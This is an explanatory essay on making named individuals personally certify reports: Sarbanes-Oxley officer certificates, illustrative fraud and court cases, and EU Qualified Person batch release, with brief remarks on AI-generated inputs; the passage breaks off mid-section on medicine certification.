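# Personal certification of safety reports: who signs, what the signature commits them to, and whether it works for machine-generated data

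## What it means to make a named person answer for a report

An attestation duty legally requires a named person to state formally that a report, product or finding meets a specified standard. That person is the signer, and the text above the signature is the certificate. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company certify its financial reports. In the European Union, an expert called a Qualified Person certifies each batch of medicine before release. In aviation, engineers employed by the manufacturer sign compliance findings for the regulator. A signer whose certificate is false can be penalized personally, whatever happens to the employer.

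### The problem of many hands

Suppose that a large manufacturer files a false safety report that several hundred people worked on. Technicians ran the tests, analysts condensed the results, a committee chose which results to include, and lawyers edited the wording. An investigator who interviews all of them may find nobody who both wrote the false statement and knew it was false.

By the spring of 2012, General Motors staff knew that a faulty ignition switch could stop airbags from deploying, according to a 2015 release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. GM was required to tell the regulator within five days but took about 20 months, during which staff gave the regulator at least two incomplete and misleading presentations. The company admitted the failure to disclose and forfeited $900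 million. No employee had been charged by then, and the chief prosecutor, Preet Bharara, told reporters that responsibility for reporting was too diffuse to pin on one person. "A particular person may have had only partial knowledge," he said, according to Claims Journal's *Problem of Corporate Siloing an Obstacle in Charging GM Employees* (2015). Anton Valukas, the lawyer who investigated for GM's board, interviewed more than 230 witnesses and described a lack of accountability and "byzantine committee structures" in his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014).

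Still, some people at GM knew a good deal. One engineer approved a switch that fell below GM's own specification, later altered it without changing the part number, and then told the company's safety engineers that he had never changed it. Other staff kept the airbag investigation outside the normal recall process. Bharara also faced a legal obstacle, because prosecutors generally have to prove criminal intent and selling a dangerous car was not in itself a crime. Different people at GM each knew part of what had happened, and prosecutors could not tie what any one of them knew to an offence.

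The Justice Department charged Mark Forkner, formerly chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX, with deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration about the aircraft, whose two crashes killed 346 people. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. He was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges, and one juror blamed a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to Flying's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case*. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the government's request, under a deal worth $1.1 billion, according to PBS News' *Boeing won't face criminal charge over 737 Max crashes that killed hundreds* (2025).

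The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, he argued, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for it to any of them. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues use a stricter definition, quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their book, in which the problem arises when the collective can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome but none of its members can. The two definitions call for different remedies. A better investigation may help if a culprit exists and is merely hard to find, but if no individual did enough wrong to carry the blame, someone has to take on the responsibility before the failure happens.

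Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues for appointing particular people in advance to monitor how an organization works, so that if they neglect the job "we will know whom to blame", even where many people contributed to the failure. Thompson observes that leaders who "take responsibility" after a disaster seldom suffer for it, and that the gesture often cuts short the search for anyone else at fault. Blaming only the organization treats all its members as equally guilty or equally excused.

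An attestation duty applies the same idea to a document. The law chooses one person, before anything has gone wrong, to sign a statement. Thompson thinks the overseers also need independence and information, and that adding the task to an existing officer's job description is not enough. A law that requires a chief executive to sign the certificate does roughly that, and the chief executive usually has an interest in a favourable report.

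Machine learning increases the number of people involved. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper and colleagues (2022) follow the work from formulating a problem to monitoring a deployed model, and find the process so diffuse and changeable that it is extremely difficult to tell who is accountable.

### Responsible, answerable, liable

People use "responsible" to describe several relationships a person can have to a false report. Being responsible for a task means the task was yours to do. Being answerable means somebody may demand an explanation from you. Being liable means the law may sanction you, or others may justly blame you, because your explanation was not good enough.

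In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher R. A. Duff uses the example of a driver who hits a parked car to separate answerability from liability. The car's owner can ask for an explanation before knowing whether the driver did anything wrong. The driver is not to blame if the steering failed despite careful maintenance, or if they swerved to avoid a small boy, but is to blame if they swerved to avoid a snail. The driver has to answer to the owner in all of these cases.

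If a test report is false, the technician who recorded the figures is responsible for recording them, but the manager who signed the report is answerable for it. The regulator can go to her first without reconstructing who did what. Whether she is also liable depends on her answer. Criminal courts ordinarily demand an answer only after the prosecution has proved both the act and the guilty state of mind. Until then, Duff points out, the defendant has nothing to answer for. A signature does not by itself change that burden of proof, but it does settle who will have to explain the report, and to whom. Duff holds in another paper, *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, that people are always responsible to some person or body within a social practice, and a certificate is usually addressed to one.

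Some proposals give a named person a task without requiring them to certify anything. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that each large AI developer name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework, the document that sets out how the company tests for and responds to severe risks. That officer would have a duty to attest only if the law also required a formal statement that the framework, or a report made under it, met some standard.

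### The six parts of an attestation duty

Attestation duties differ a great deal in strength, and six questions bring out most of the differences.

1. Who signs? Legislators can choose by rank or by knowledge. A chief executive can order a fault corrected but did not see the tests; the test engineer saw them and may have no power to stop a launch. California's privacy regulations try to get both, according to the law firm Kelley Kronenberg: the signer of a risk assessment must sit on the executive management team, have direct responsibility for compliance and know enough to give accurate information. Delegation to compliance staff is prohibited.
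2. What does the certificate say? "This report is accurate" is a promise about the world. "To my knowledge this report is accurate" is a promise about the signer's mind, and it can be true of a false report. "We followed the procedure" can be true of a dangerous product.
3. What must the signer check first? Many duties call for a reasonable inquiry, meaning the checking that a competent person would have done. Hardly any senior signer can repeat the underlying work, so the rules also have to settle how far reliance on other people's work is acceptable.
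4. Does the signature come before or after the risk? A medicine batch stays in the warehouse until someone certifies it. A financial certificate describes a period that has already ended, so it can correct the record or deter the next fraud but cannot hold anything back.
5. Can the signer refuse? This depends on the signer's job security, and on whether the organization can simply find another signature.
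6. What sanction follows a false certificate, and what must the authorities show about the signer before they impose it? The second half of that question is the fault standard.

The launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 is the usual example of how a refusal to sign can fail. Allan McDonald directed the booster rocket project at the contractor Morton Thiokol, and his job included signing the form that approved a launch. The night before the launch, he refused to sign because he thought the risk was too great. In an interview carried by LAist, he recalled believing that refusing put his job and career at stake. The Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* reports that a more senior Thiokol official, Kilminster, then signed in his place. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that those who decided to launch did not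 know of the engineers' continuing opposition or the contractor's original written advice against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The rules let a colleague sign instead of McDonald, and his refusal did not reach the people who needed to know about it.

### Fault standards, with one false figure

Suppose a manager signs a report on forty tests of a pressure valve. The report says the valve burst at 90 bar in test 31, but it burst at 60. The fault standard determines what the authorities must prove about her. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, gives the usual definitions for most fault standards.

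Under a knowledge standard, they must show that she was aware the figure was false, for instance because she had read the test log. Under the Code, awareness of a high probability that the figure was false also counts as knowledge, unless she actually believed it was true. A manager who suspects a problem with test 31 and avoids opening the log for that reason therefore gains little protection.

Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Suppose the manager knew that the test rig had failed its calibration that week, and signed the report without asking whether anyone had repeated the tests. She did not know that any figure was wrong, but she knew that some might be and signed anyway.

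Negligence does not require awareness of the risk. The manager never thought about calibration or compared the report with the log, though a reasonable person in her position would have. For criminal purposes the Code again requires a gross departure from reasonable care, while civil liability commonly requires only an ordinary lapse.

Strict liability requires only a false statement. The manager would be liable even if she had checked the log carefully and it read 90 because a sensor had failed in a way that no competent inspection would have caught. Outside minor violations, the Code accepts strict liability only where the legislature plainly intended it. The due diligence defence is a common compromise between negligence and strict liability. Duff's example is Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, under which a shopkeeper who sells unsafe food commits an offence unless she proves that she took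 all reasonable precautions. Under a similar rule, our manager would have to answer for the figure once the authorities showed it to be false, but she would avoid liability by proving that she had checked it with all reasonable care.

Requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge will let guilty people escape, lengthen trials and weaken deterrence, but requiring no proof about the signer's state of mind will lead courts to punish people who did all that anyone could ask. Duff thinks it is unjust to convict people who are not at fault, and that seems right for any offence that carries prison or disgrace. For attestation duties, a bare knowledge standard also gives signers a reason to learn as little as possible. GM's case shows how far partial knowledge can protect people. If one of them had been named in advance, Bharara would have known whom to question, but that would not have proved what the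 person knew, so the duty to check matters as much as the penalty.

American law sometimes holds executives responsible for violations they did not know about, even if they signed nothing. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975), the defendant was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with some 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. The Court upheld his conviction, which carried a fine of $50 on each of five counts. The government did not have to prove that Park knew of any wrongdoing, only that he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so, though an executive may argue in his defense that he was powerless. Park's reliance on subordinates looked weak because the Food and Drug Administration had written to him about a Philadelphia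 warehouse the year before, and largely the same people looked after both. Justice Stewart, dissenting, read the majority's test as "the language of negligence" and agreed with it, but objected that the trial judge had left jurors to decide what a "responsible relation" to the warehouse meant. A certificate would have settled some of that question for them, because it establishes in advance who is responsible for knowing.

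### Why financial reporting belongs here

Reformers in other fields who want personal certification mostly start from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers financial reports rather than safety reports. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Legislative Proposals* (2022) would amend the Act to cover cybersecurity reporting. New York's financial regulator had already required a senior officer to certify compliance with its cybersecurity rules in 2017, a requirement that the law firm White and Williams describes as modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley. For AI, the preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes personal certification, independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body.

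A commentary in Fortune (2026) also compares AI safety checks with company accounts, but it proposes copying the outside auditor rather than the personal signature. Sarbanes-Oxley includes both, so evidence that the Act improved accounts does not show that the signature caused the improvement.

In The Regulatory Review's *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* (2019), Sierra Blazer and Cary Coglianese propose that the heads of aircraft manufacturers certify safety as they certify accounts. They answer the objection that a chief executive cannot judge technical safety data by arguing that no chief executive knows every bookkeeping entry either, and that the job is to choose capable people, oversee the controls and set the tone. This is persuasive as long as someone below the executive can check the entries. Kelley Kronenberg doubts that this holds for California's risk assessments,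 where executives certify, under penalty of perjury, assessments of machine learning models that even their builders often cannot fully explain. Corporate Compliance Insights describes a similar difficulty in finance, where AI tools now draft commentary and propose journal entries that become part of the record an officer certifies.

A human signature on a safety report is meant to give the public someone who can fairly answer for it. When an automated system produces the test results, the gradings or the text, the signer may instead be what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. Which of these the signer is depends largely on what she can check, and on whether the certificate claims more than that.

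## How a chief executive and finance chief certify a financial report

The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, and the telecoms company WorldCom followed in the summer of 2002. Enron had shifted losses off its own books into a network of subsidiaries, while WorldCom's misstatements looked like simple fraud, according to a law-review comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2003). When the comment appeared, prosecutors had indicted 19 Enron employees but had not tied the two top executives, Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, to the accounting fraud. (A jury convicted both men in 2006.)

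Even before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US law held senior officers responsible for false reports. They signed the company's filings and were subject to the general antifraud rules, as the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), noted in *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002). But the authorities often had to show what an executive knew, and a senior executive at a large company could say that nobody had told him. In March 2002 President Bush proposed that chief executives personally vouch for their companies' disclosures every quarter, and in June the SEC proposed its own rule. Congress then wrote a more detailed version into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July and gave the SEC 30 days to put it into force.

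Congress requires executives to sign two differently worded certificates about the same report. The SEC enforces the first, required by section 302 of the Act, mostly through civil cases. Section 906, codified in the criminal code as 18 U.S.C. 1350, requires the second and attaches prison terms to it. The American Bar Association's *Certification of Disclosure in Certain Exchange Act Reports* (2003), a letter from its securities law committee to the SEC, traces the drafting. A conference of the House and Senate expanded the section 302 certificate into six clauses, apparently copied from an earlier bill by Representative LaFalce. Section 906 came from Senators Biden and Hatch as an amendment on the Senate floor. The conference edited it but never matched it to section 302, and nobody explained why.

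### From the business unit to the filing

Certification starts with disclosure controls and procedures, the routines a company uses to record the information it must disclose and get it to management in time for a decision. They are broader than bookkeeping controls because the SEC expects them to capture developments and risks in the business as well as figures. A failed product test may therefore need to be recorded, just as an unpaid invoice would be. The SEC prescribed no particular procedure and left each company to design one to suit its business.

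The SEC recommended that every company set up a disclosure committee to consider whether information is material, which in securities law means that a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider it important. The committee reports to the chief executive and finance chief, who remain responsible for the controls.

The committee depends on what the business units report, and companies use sub-certifications at this stage. *How CEOs, CFOs Can Avoid Criminal Exposure Under Sarbanes-Oxley Certification Provisions*, by three Kirkland & Ellis lawyers in the Business Crimes Bulletin, described the practice soon after the Act. Executives in charge of business units and staff functions certify the figures that head office combines into the group accounts, and the people who prepare the report certify their part of it. Neither section 302 nor the SEC's 2002 release requires sub-certifications,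 but they give the top two officers signed assurances to rely on when making a public statement about work they did not do.

The officers then read the draft and evaluate the controls. The SEC estimated that the new certificate would add five hours of work to a foreign company's annual report, which it described as "reading and thinking critically about" the report. It assumed that the company already had procedures for collecting the information. Five hours is a short time for a long annual report, so the estimate only makes sense if the officers rely heavily on their subordinates.

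The chief executive and finance chief must each sign personally. *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, Rule 15d-14 in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars anyone from signing for them under a power of attorney. Rule 13a-14 imposes the same duty on companies that report under a different section of the securities laws. The people who hold the two jobs at the time of filing must sign, so a finance chief who arrived last week certifies a quarter she did not work. When Allan McDonald refused to sign the *Challenger* launch form at Morton Thiokol, a more senior official could sign instead, but a listed company whose finance chief refuses has to persuade her, replace her or file without a certificate.

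The SEC also fixed the wording of the section 302 certificate, and officers may not change it, even where the change looks trivial. A finance chief with doubts about one subsidiary therefore cannot write them into the certificate. She has to get the report corrected, have the problem disclosed in it, or decline to sign.

Finally, the company attaches the section 302 and section 906 certificates to the report as exhibits and submits it to the SEC. Each officer signs a separate section 302 certificate, but both may sign the same section 906 certificate. As of August 2026, the SEC had last amended Rule 15d-14 in 2018, before companies began using generative AI to draft commentary and propose journal entries. The rule does not address how a company produced its figures, and officers sign the same fixed wording whether a bookkeeper or a machine proposed an entry.

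### The section 302 certificate, clause by clause

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lists the six things that each officer must certify. Only two include the words "based on the officer's knowledge" or their equivalent.

| Clause | What the officer certifies | Limited to the officer's knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The officer has reviewed the report | No |
| 2 | The report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and leaves out no material fact that it needs in order not to mislead | Yes |
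| 3 | The financial statements and other financial information fairly present the company's condition and results in all material respects | Yes |
| 4 | The officers are responsible for the controls, designed them so that material information reaches the officers, evaluated them within the previous 90 days, and gave their conclusions in the report | No |
| 5 | The officers have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about all significant deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls | No |
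| 6 | The report indicates whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation | No |

Since the SEC revised the form in 2003, officers have also taken responsibility for designing the company's internal control over financial reporting. The knowledge limit still applies only to clauses 2 and 3.

Those two clauses concern the report itself, and an officer can honestly sign them when the report is false, provided the officer doesn't know that it is. The SEC wrote that the knowledge wording was not meant to change officers' existing obligations. Clause 3 goes further than an auditor's usual opinion in one respect. Auditors state that accounts are fair according to accepted accounting principles, while officers certify that the financial information is fair, with no reference to those principles. If the accounting rules allow a treatment that gives investors a distorted picture,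 the officers must ensure that the rest of the report corrects it.

Clause 4 concerns the officers' own conduct, which they can hardly claim not to know about. It also weakens the excuse that clauses 2 and 3 leave open, that an officer did not know of a material fact. She has already certified that she designed controls "to ensure" that such facts reach her, and an investigator will ask why this one did not. The Kirkland lawyers thought this would make ignorance difficult to argue in any investigation. That seems right, but "to ensure" describes a purpose, and a single missed fact does not prove that the officer lacked that purpose or designed the controls badly.

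The SEC has brought cases over the controls clauses. Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Charges CEO CFO with Sarbanes Oxley Violations* (2014) describes one against Sherman and Cummings, two officers of QSGI. According to the SEC's orders, they signed an annual report containing a false management report on internal controls, and falsely certified that they had disclosed all significant deficiencies to the auditors.

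### Section 906 and its two penalty tiers

The section 906 certificate is shorter. The chief executive and finance chief certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act, and that its information fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects. The certificate is not limited to what the officers know, and only the fair-presentation half is limited to material matters. Under a literal reading, an officer who knows about one trivial formal defect certifies falsely. The Kirkland lawyers doubted that courts would accept this reading or that prosecutors would try it.

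The American Bar Association's committee worried more about private lawsuits than about prosecution. Prosecutors have to prove knowledge however the certificate is worded, but investors who sue over a public document might treat an unqualified statement as a guarantee. The committee asked the SEC to let companies submit the certificate confidentially, or else to let officers add knowledge and materiality limits. The current rule requires companies to include the certificate as an exhibit, but they "furnish" it rather than "file" it, an approach the committee had supported as a fallback.

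PolicyRisk's *Failure of Corporate Officers to Certify Financial Reports* reproduces the penalties. An officer who certifies a report "knowing" that it does not meet the requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the officer "willfully certifies" it. Despite the section's title, neither penalty, as worded, covers an officer who refuses to certify.

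The maximum prison sentence rises from ten years to twenty if the officer acted wilfully rather than just knowingly. The Supreme Court's usual definitions of these terms come from *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about selling guns without a licence. A person acts knowingly if he knows the facts that make up the offence, and wilfully if he also knows that his conduct is unlawful. The Kirkland lawyers found the distinction unhelpful here, because even under the lower tier the officer must know that the report fails the legal requirements. An executive who knows that a report breaks the securities laws, and certifies that it complies with them, is unlikely to believe that this is lawful.

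Gerald Walpin reached much the same conclusion in *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute*, a paper for the Federalist Society. He cited a Supreme Court case on food stamp misuse, in which the Court held that "knowingly" itself required proof that the defendant knew his conduct was unauthorized or illegal. Walpin predicted that the two tiers would serve mainly as a bargaining tool, with prosecutors offering the ten-year maximum to defendants who plead guilty or cooperate.

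### Thirty million dollars booked early

To see how the certificates fit together, suppose a machinery group reports $1.2 billion of sales and $60 million of profit for its fourth quarter. On 30 December, a sales manager at one subsidiary shipped $30 million of machines to a customer who did not want them until February, and promised in a side letter that the customer could return them until then. The sale belongs in the next quarter. The machines cost $18 million to make, so booking the sale early added $12 million of profit. The true figures are $1.17 billion of sales and $48 million of profit. The report overstates sales by less than 3 percent but profit by 25 percent, which a reasonable shareholder would want to know.

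The sales manager knows everything. He signs nothing that leaves the subsidiary.

The subsidiary's controller, who keeps its accounts, books the sale after seeing an invoice and a shipping record, but no one has shown her the side letter. She signs a sub-certification stating that, to her knowledge, the unit recorded its revenue according to group policy. Her statement is true because she doesn't know that the revenue is wrong.

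The subsidiary's president has heard that the customer was "doing us a favour" by taking the machines early. He does not ask what the favour was and signs the same form as the controller. He may not know the sale is improper, but he has noticed a risk and ignored it, which is close to recklessness.

At head office, the disclosure committee notices how much the subsidiary sold in the last two days of the year. One member asks the president, who replies in a single line that demand was strong. The committee records the answer and clears the draft. The group's finance chief reads the report, sees a full set of sub-certifications and no open questions from the committee, and signs both certificates, and the chief executive also signs both.

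The two executives who signed the public certificates knew nothing about what had happened, and the only person who knew the whole story signed nothing. At each level, people passed upward only what they could truthfully put on a form, and no form mentioned the side letter. The president was suspicious, but when the committee asked him a question, his reply reassured everyone above him.

On these facts the finance chief has committed no crime under section 906, because she did not know that the report was false. Clauses 2 and 3 of her section 302 certificate are true, but her position on clause 4 is weaker. Side letters are a common way to book sales early, and a sub-certification form that asked sales staff about them might have caught this one. The Kirkland lawyers warned that even extensive procedures could lead to liability if they "intentionally or foreseeably" fail to make the top officers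 aware of material problems. A regulator and her lawyers could dispute whether the gap in her form was foreseeable.

The chain gives investigators a place to start, because the president signed the form. But section 906 applies only to the two top officers' statement. The president gave his sub-certification to his employer, and if the state punishes him at all, it will do so under another law, such as the general fraud statutes.

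If the president instead phones the finance chief the night before she signs and tells her about the side letter, and she signs anyway, clauses 2 and 3 are false and she has knowingly made a false certification under section 906. To prove it, prosecutors need evidence of the call, and their main witness is the president, who has a strong motive to shift the blame to her.

### HealthSouth and the problem of proving knowledge

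Prosecutors had that kind of evidence in the first case against a chief executive under the Act. HealthSouth ran surgery and rehabilitation centres at about 1,800 locations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of its founder and chief executive, *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, conspirators added about $2.7 billion of fictitious income to the company's books between 1996 and March 2003. When earnings fell short of Wall Street's expectations, senior officers had the accounting staff make up the difference with false entries, which some of them called "filling the gap". They made few false entries for certain facilities in states where regulators required separate audits, presumably because another auditor would have checked those facilities' books.

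The certificate became a legal requirement in mid-2002, when the alleged fraud was already about six years old. According to the indictment, Scrushy used money and appeals to loyalty to keep his senior officers signing false reports and certificates. He allegedly suggested that they could reduce the false figures over time, and reminded them that they had already committed illegal acts. Requiring a new signature has limited effect in such cases, because an officer who has helped to falsify earlier reports can hardly refuse to sign the next certificate without exposing himself.

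Two former executives, William Owens and Weston Smith, pleaded guilty in March 2003 to offences that included false certification. By the end of Scrushy's trial, 15 former executives had pleaded guilty, including five former finance chiefs who had testified against him, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. Scrushy blamed the finance chiefs. Before the trial, his lawyer argued that Sarbanes-Oxley made criminals of officers who meant no wrong, the trade magazine CFO reported.

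In November 2004, Judge Karon Bowdre of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama rejected a constitutional challenge to section 906. Prosecutors had brought the certification counts under the 20-year tier. Her opinion in *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy* said that on those counts the jury would first have to decide whether the reports failed to present HealthSouth's condition fairly in all material respects and, if so, whether Scrushy had willingly certified them while knowing this.

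In one passage, Bowdre described wilfulness as acting intentionally and not by accident. On that reading the two tiers would cover almost the same conduct, since hardly anyone certifies a financial report by accident. But she also adopted the prosecutors' own summary as a fair account of what they had to prove: that Scrushy knew the report was materially false, knew that the law forbade a false certification, and specifically intended to break the law. This reading separates the higher tier from the lower one but makes it very hard to prove, and the prosecutors acknowledged that they faced a heavy burden.

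Prosecutors had charged Scrushy with three false certifications. Judge Bowdre threw out one after the prosecution rested and another shortly before closing arguments, leaving the jury one certification count, according to Alabama Public Radio (2005). CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reported that jurors acquitted Scrushy on all 36 remaining counts after 21 days of deliberation. Jurors doubted the former finance chiefs' testimony, according to a Washington Post article reprinted by the University of Wollongong. A judge in the SEC's separate civil case had already found that such testimony lacked credibility, and called a secret recording of Scrushy "ambivalent at best".

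The acquittal is weak evidence about section 906 because the certification charge was not central to the case. Legal experts told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that a conviction on that charge alone would have been surprising once jurors had rejected the conspiracy and fraud charges. But even with Scrushy's signature on the certificate, prosecutors had to prove what he knew, and they relied on colleagues who had admitted to the fraud and hoped for lighter sentences. The following year, another jury convicted Scrushy in an unrelated bribery case (JURIST, *Former Alabama governor, ex-HealthSouth CEO convicted of bribery, fraud*, 2006).

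### A chief executive who did not read the report

The SEC can bring a civil case on less evidence of knowledge. In a complaint against Cedric Kushner Promotions, a New York boxing promoter with six full-time employees, the SEC (2004) alleged that the company filed its first annual report with forged auditors' signatures. The company needed to file on 20 May 2003 to keep its shares on a trading board. At 2 a.m. that day, its auditor told the chief executive, Cedric Kushner, that the audit was incomplete. The company filed anyway at about 9:45 p.m., with accounts that misstated total assets by more than 100 percent.

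According to the complaint, Kushner signed both the report and the section 302 certificate without reading either, because a director told him they were ready. The SEC argued that the certification rule required him to review the filing and take reasonable steps to check its accuracy, and that because he had failed to do so, he "knew, or was reckless in not knowing" that the accounts were false. It did not claim that he had studied the false figures.

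The certificate states that the officer has reviewed the report. It doesn't promise reasonable steps, but the SEC based a duty of reasonable inquiry on that statement. The lawyer Cydney Posner wrote in *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* that the SEC could apply the same charge in "far less egregious circumstances". Kushner and his company settled in November 2005, according to *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Cedric Kushner Promotions, Inc* (Griesa, 2006). *CFO* reported that the company agreed to appoint a new chief executive and finance chief. The SEC announced that the company's former finance officer, James DiLorenzo, accepted a civil penalty and a temporary bar on serving as an officer or director of a public company.

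The finance chief in the machinery group also relied on other people, but she read the report, her committee questioned the odd figure, and a named executive answered. Kushner allegedly relied on one director's word on the day his auditor repeatedly told him the audit was unfinished. Most people would call his reliance unreasonable, but not hers. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as a chief executive who reads the report, notices that one subsidiary's sub-certification is missing, and signs because the deadline is that evening.

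Under section 906, such an executive would probably escape conviction unless prosecutors could show wilful blindness. Senator Biden told the Senate that the section would not punish ignorance, mistake or "even sloppiness", though he warned executives against deliberate ignorance. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* argues that Congress should replace the two certificates with one and make reckless certification a crime, because executives would then take more care over accuracy. Executives could then also go to prison for checking too little, although the Act and the SEC's rules largely leave each company to decide how much checking is enough.

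### *SEC v. Jensen* and the officers' pay

In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, confirmed that the SEC can sue chief executives and finance chiefs under Rule 13a-14 for signing false or misleading certificates. According to a summary on JD Supra, the court held that officers may not sign a certificate "without a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate". This is close to the duty the SEC had asserted against Kushner.

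The court's majority declined to decide what state of mind the SEC must prove, but cited another appeals court's ruling that related reporting rules do not require proof of any guilty state of mind. A concurring opinion would have required knowledge or at least recklessness. If the concurrence is right, the finance chief who never heard about the side letter is safe unless she ignored warning signs. If no guilty state of mind is required, the SEC might succeed by showing that her certificate was false and that she had too little basis for it, though clauses 2 and 3 would still protect an honest belief in the figures.

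*Jensen* also concerned section 304 of the Act, which applies when misconduct leads to a serious reporting failure and the company has to restate its accounts. The chief executive and finance chief must then repay the company any bonus or other incentive-based or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after it first published the false accounts, and hand over any profit from selling its shares in those months. The section does not specify whose misconduct counts, but the Ninth Circuit held that the SEC can recover the money even when the two officers did nothing wrong themselves. It was the first federal appeals court to accept that reading, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit Issues SOX Opinion*.

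For the machinery group, the sales manager's side letter would probably be enough to trigger repayment. If the finance chief received an $800,000 bonus and made $500,000 selling shares in the year after the report came out, she would owe the company $1.3 million once it restated its accounts because of the concealed letter, however carefully she had read the sub-certifications. She would keep her salary, but for many top executives salary is the smaller part of their pay. By the indictment's figures, base salary made up only about 3 percent of the $267 million that HealthSouth paid Scrushy between 1996 and 2002.

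Duff's objection to punishing people without fault has less force here than in a criminal trial. No court convicts the finance chief of anything, and the false profit may have earned her some of the money she returns. Repayment also gives her a reason to look for problems, since not knowing about them will not save her bonus. But section 304 requires her to repay the whole bonus, not just the part that came from the $12 million of false profit. She would lose it even if it had depended on refinancing the company's debt rather than on profit. The Act allows the SEC to exempt people from repayment where it thinks fit, and that discretion may be an innocent officer's best protection.

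## How a Qualified Person certifies a batch of medicine

In the European Union, nobody may sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person (QP) has certified it. Unlike a finance chief, the QP signs while the company can still keep a bad batch away from patients.

The QP's certification depends on two licences. A manufacturing authorisation lets a company make or import medicines. A marketing authorisation lets a company sell one particular medicine, and specifies its ingredients, where it is made and the tests it must pass. Regulators decide whether the medicine is safe and effective enough when they grant the marketing authorisation. The QP has the narrower job of certifying that the manufacturer made and tested one batch in the approved way and followed good manufacturing practice (GMP), the EU's rules for running a medicines factory.

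### Who may be a QP

QPs in the EU qualify by knowledge, not by rank as Sarbanes-Oxley signers do. Article 48 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires every holder of a manufacturing authorisation to have at least one QP "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. A company gives the national authority its QP's details when it applies for the authorisation. In Britain, which kept the QP role after leaving the EU, the authorisation lists the QPs by name, according to the Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice* (2025), which three British professional bodies maintain jointly.

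Article 49 of the directive requires a QP to have a university education, normally a four-year course, in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. A QP also needs at least two years' experience of analysing and testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer, though a longer degree can shorten this. The compulsory subjects come close to a pharmacy degree. Danish regulators can waive some of them, and other countries could do the same to avoid a shortage of QPs, according to a trade note, *Authority uses Margin of Interpretation regarding Qualification as QP*. Article 50 protects people who were already doing the job when the EU created the role in 1975. Article 51 lists the QP's duties, and Article 52 requires member states to enforce them through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct.

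These article numbers will soon be out of date. On 3 December 2026 the EU published Directive 2026/2649, which repeals the 2001 directive (InfoEUROPA, *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano*, 2026). It enters into force on 23 December, but most of its provisions apply only from December 2028 (EPTRI, *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted*, 2026), so QPs will work under the old articles for about two more years. In the Council of the European Union's compromise text of February 2026, the QP's articles are 151 to 154 and the qualifications move to Annex III, but the European Commission's health department, DG SANTE, warned in *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026) that legal references could still change before publication.

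The compromise text does not change the core of the duty. The QP must live and work in the EU. Chemical engineers and biotechnologists become eligible, and the required experience extends beyond laboratory analysis to supply chains and quality systems. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, a comment in the trade press, concluded that the qualification rules "do not bring a real relief", presumably for companies that struggle to find QPs.

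### One batch, from the records to the warehouse

*Annex 16* (2015) of the European Commission's guidelines on good manufacturing practice sets out how certification works. Suppose an Irish company sells a protein medicine in pre-filled syringes, which have to stay between 2 and 8 °C. A factory outside the EU makes the protein and fills 40,000 syringes. A contractor in Belgium imports and packs them, and the Irish company's Qualified Person (QP) certifies the finished batch.

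She starts with the production and laboratory records. Operators at the factory have logged each step, and supervisors have signed the log as complete. Because the syringes come from outside the EU, a laboratory in a member state must also analyse them fully, measuring at least the active substance and running any other tests the marketing authorisation requires. An agreement between the EU and the exporting country can relieve the QP of this duty.

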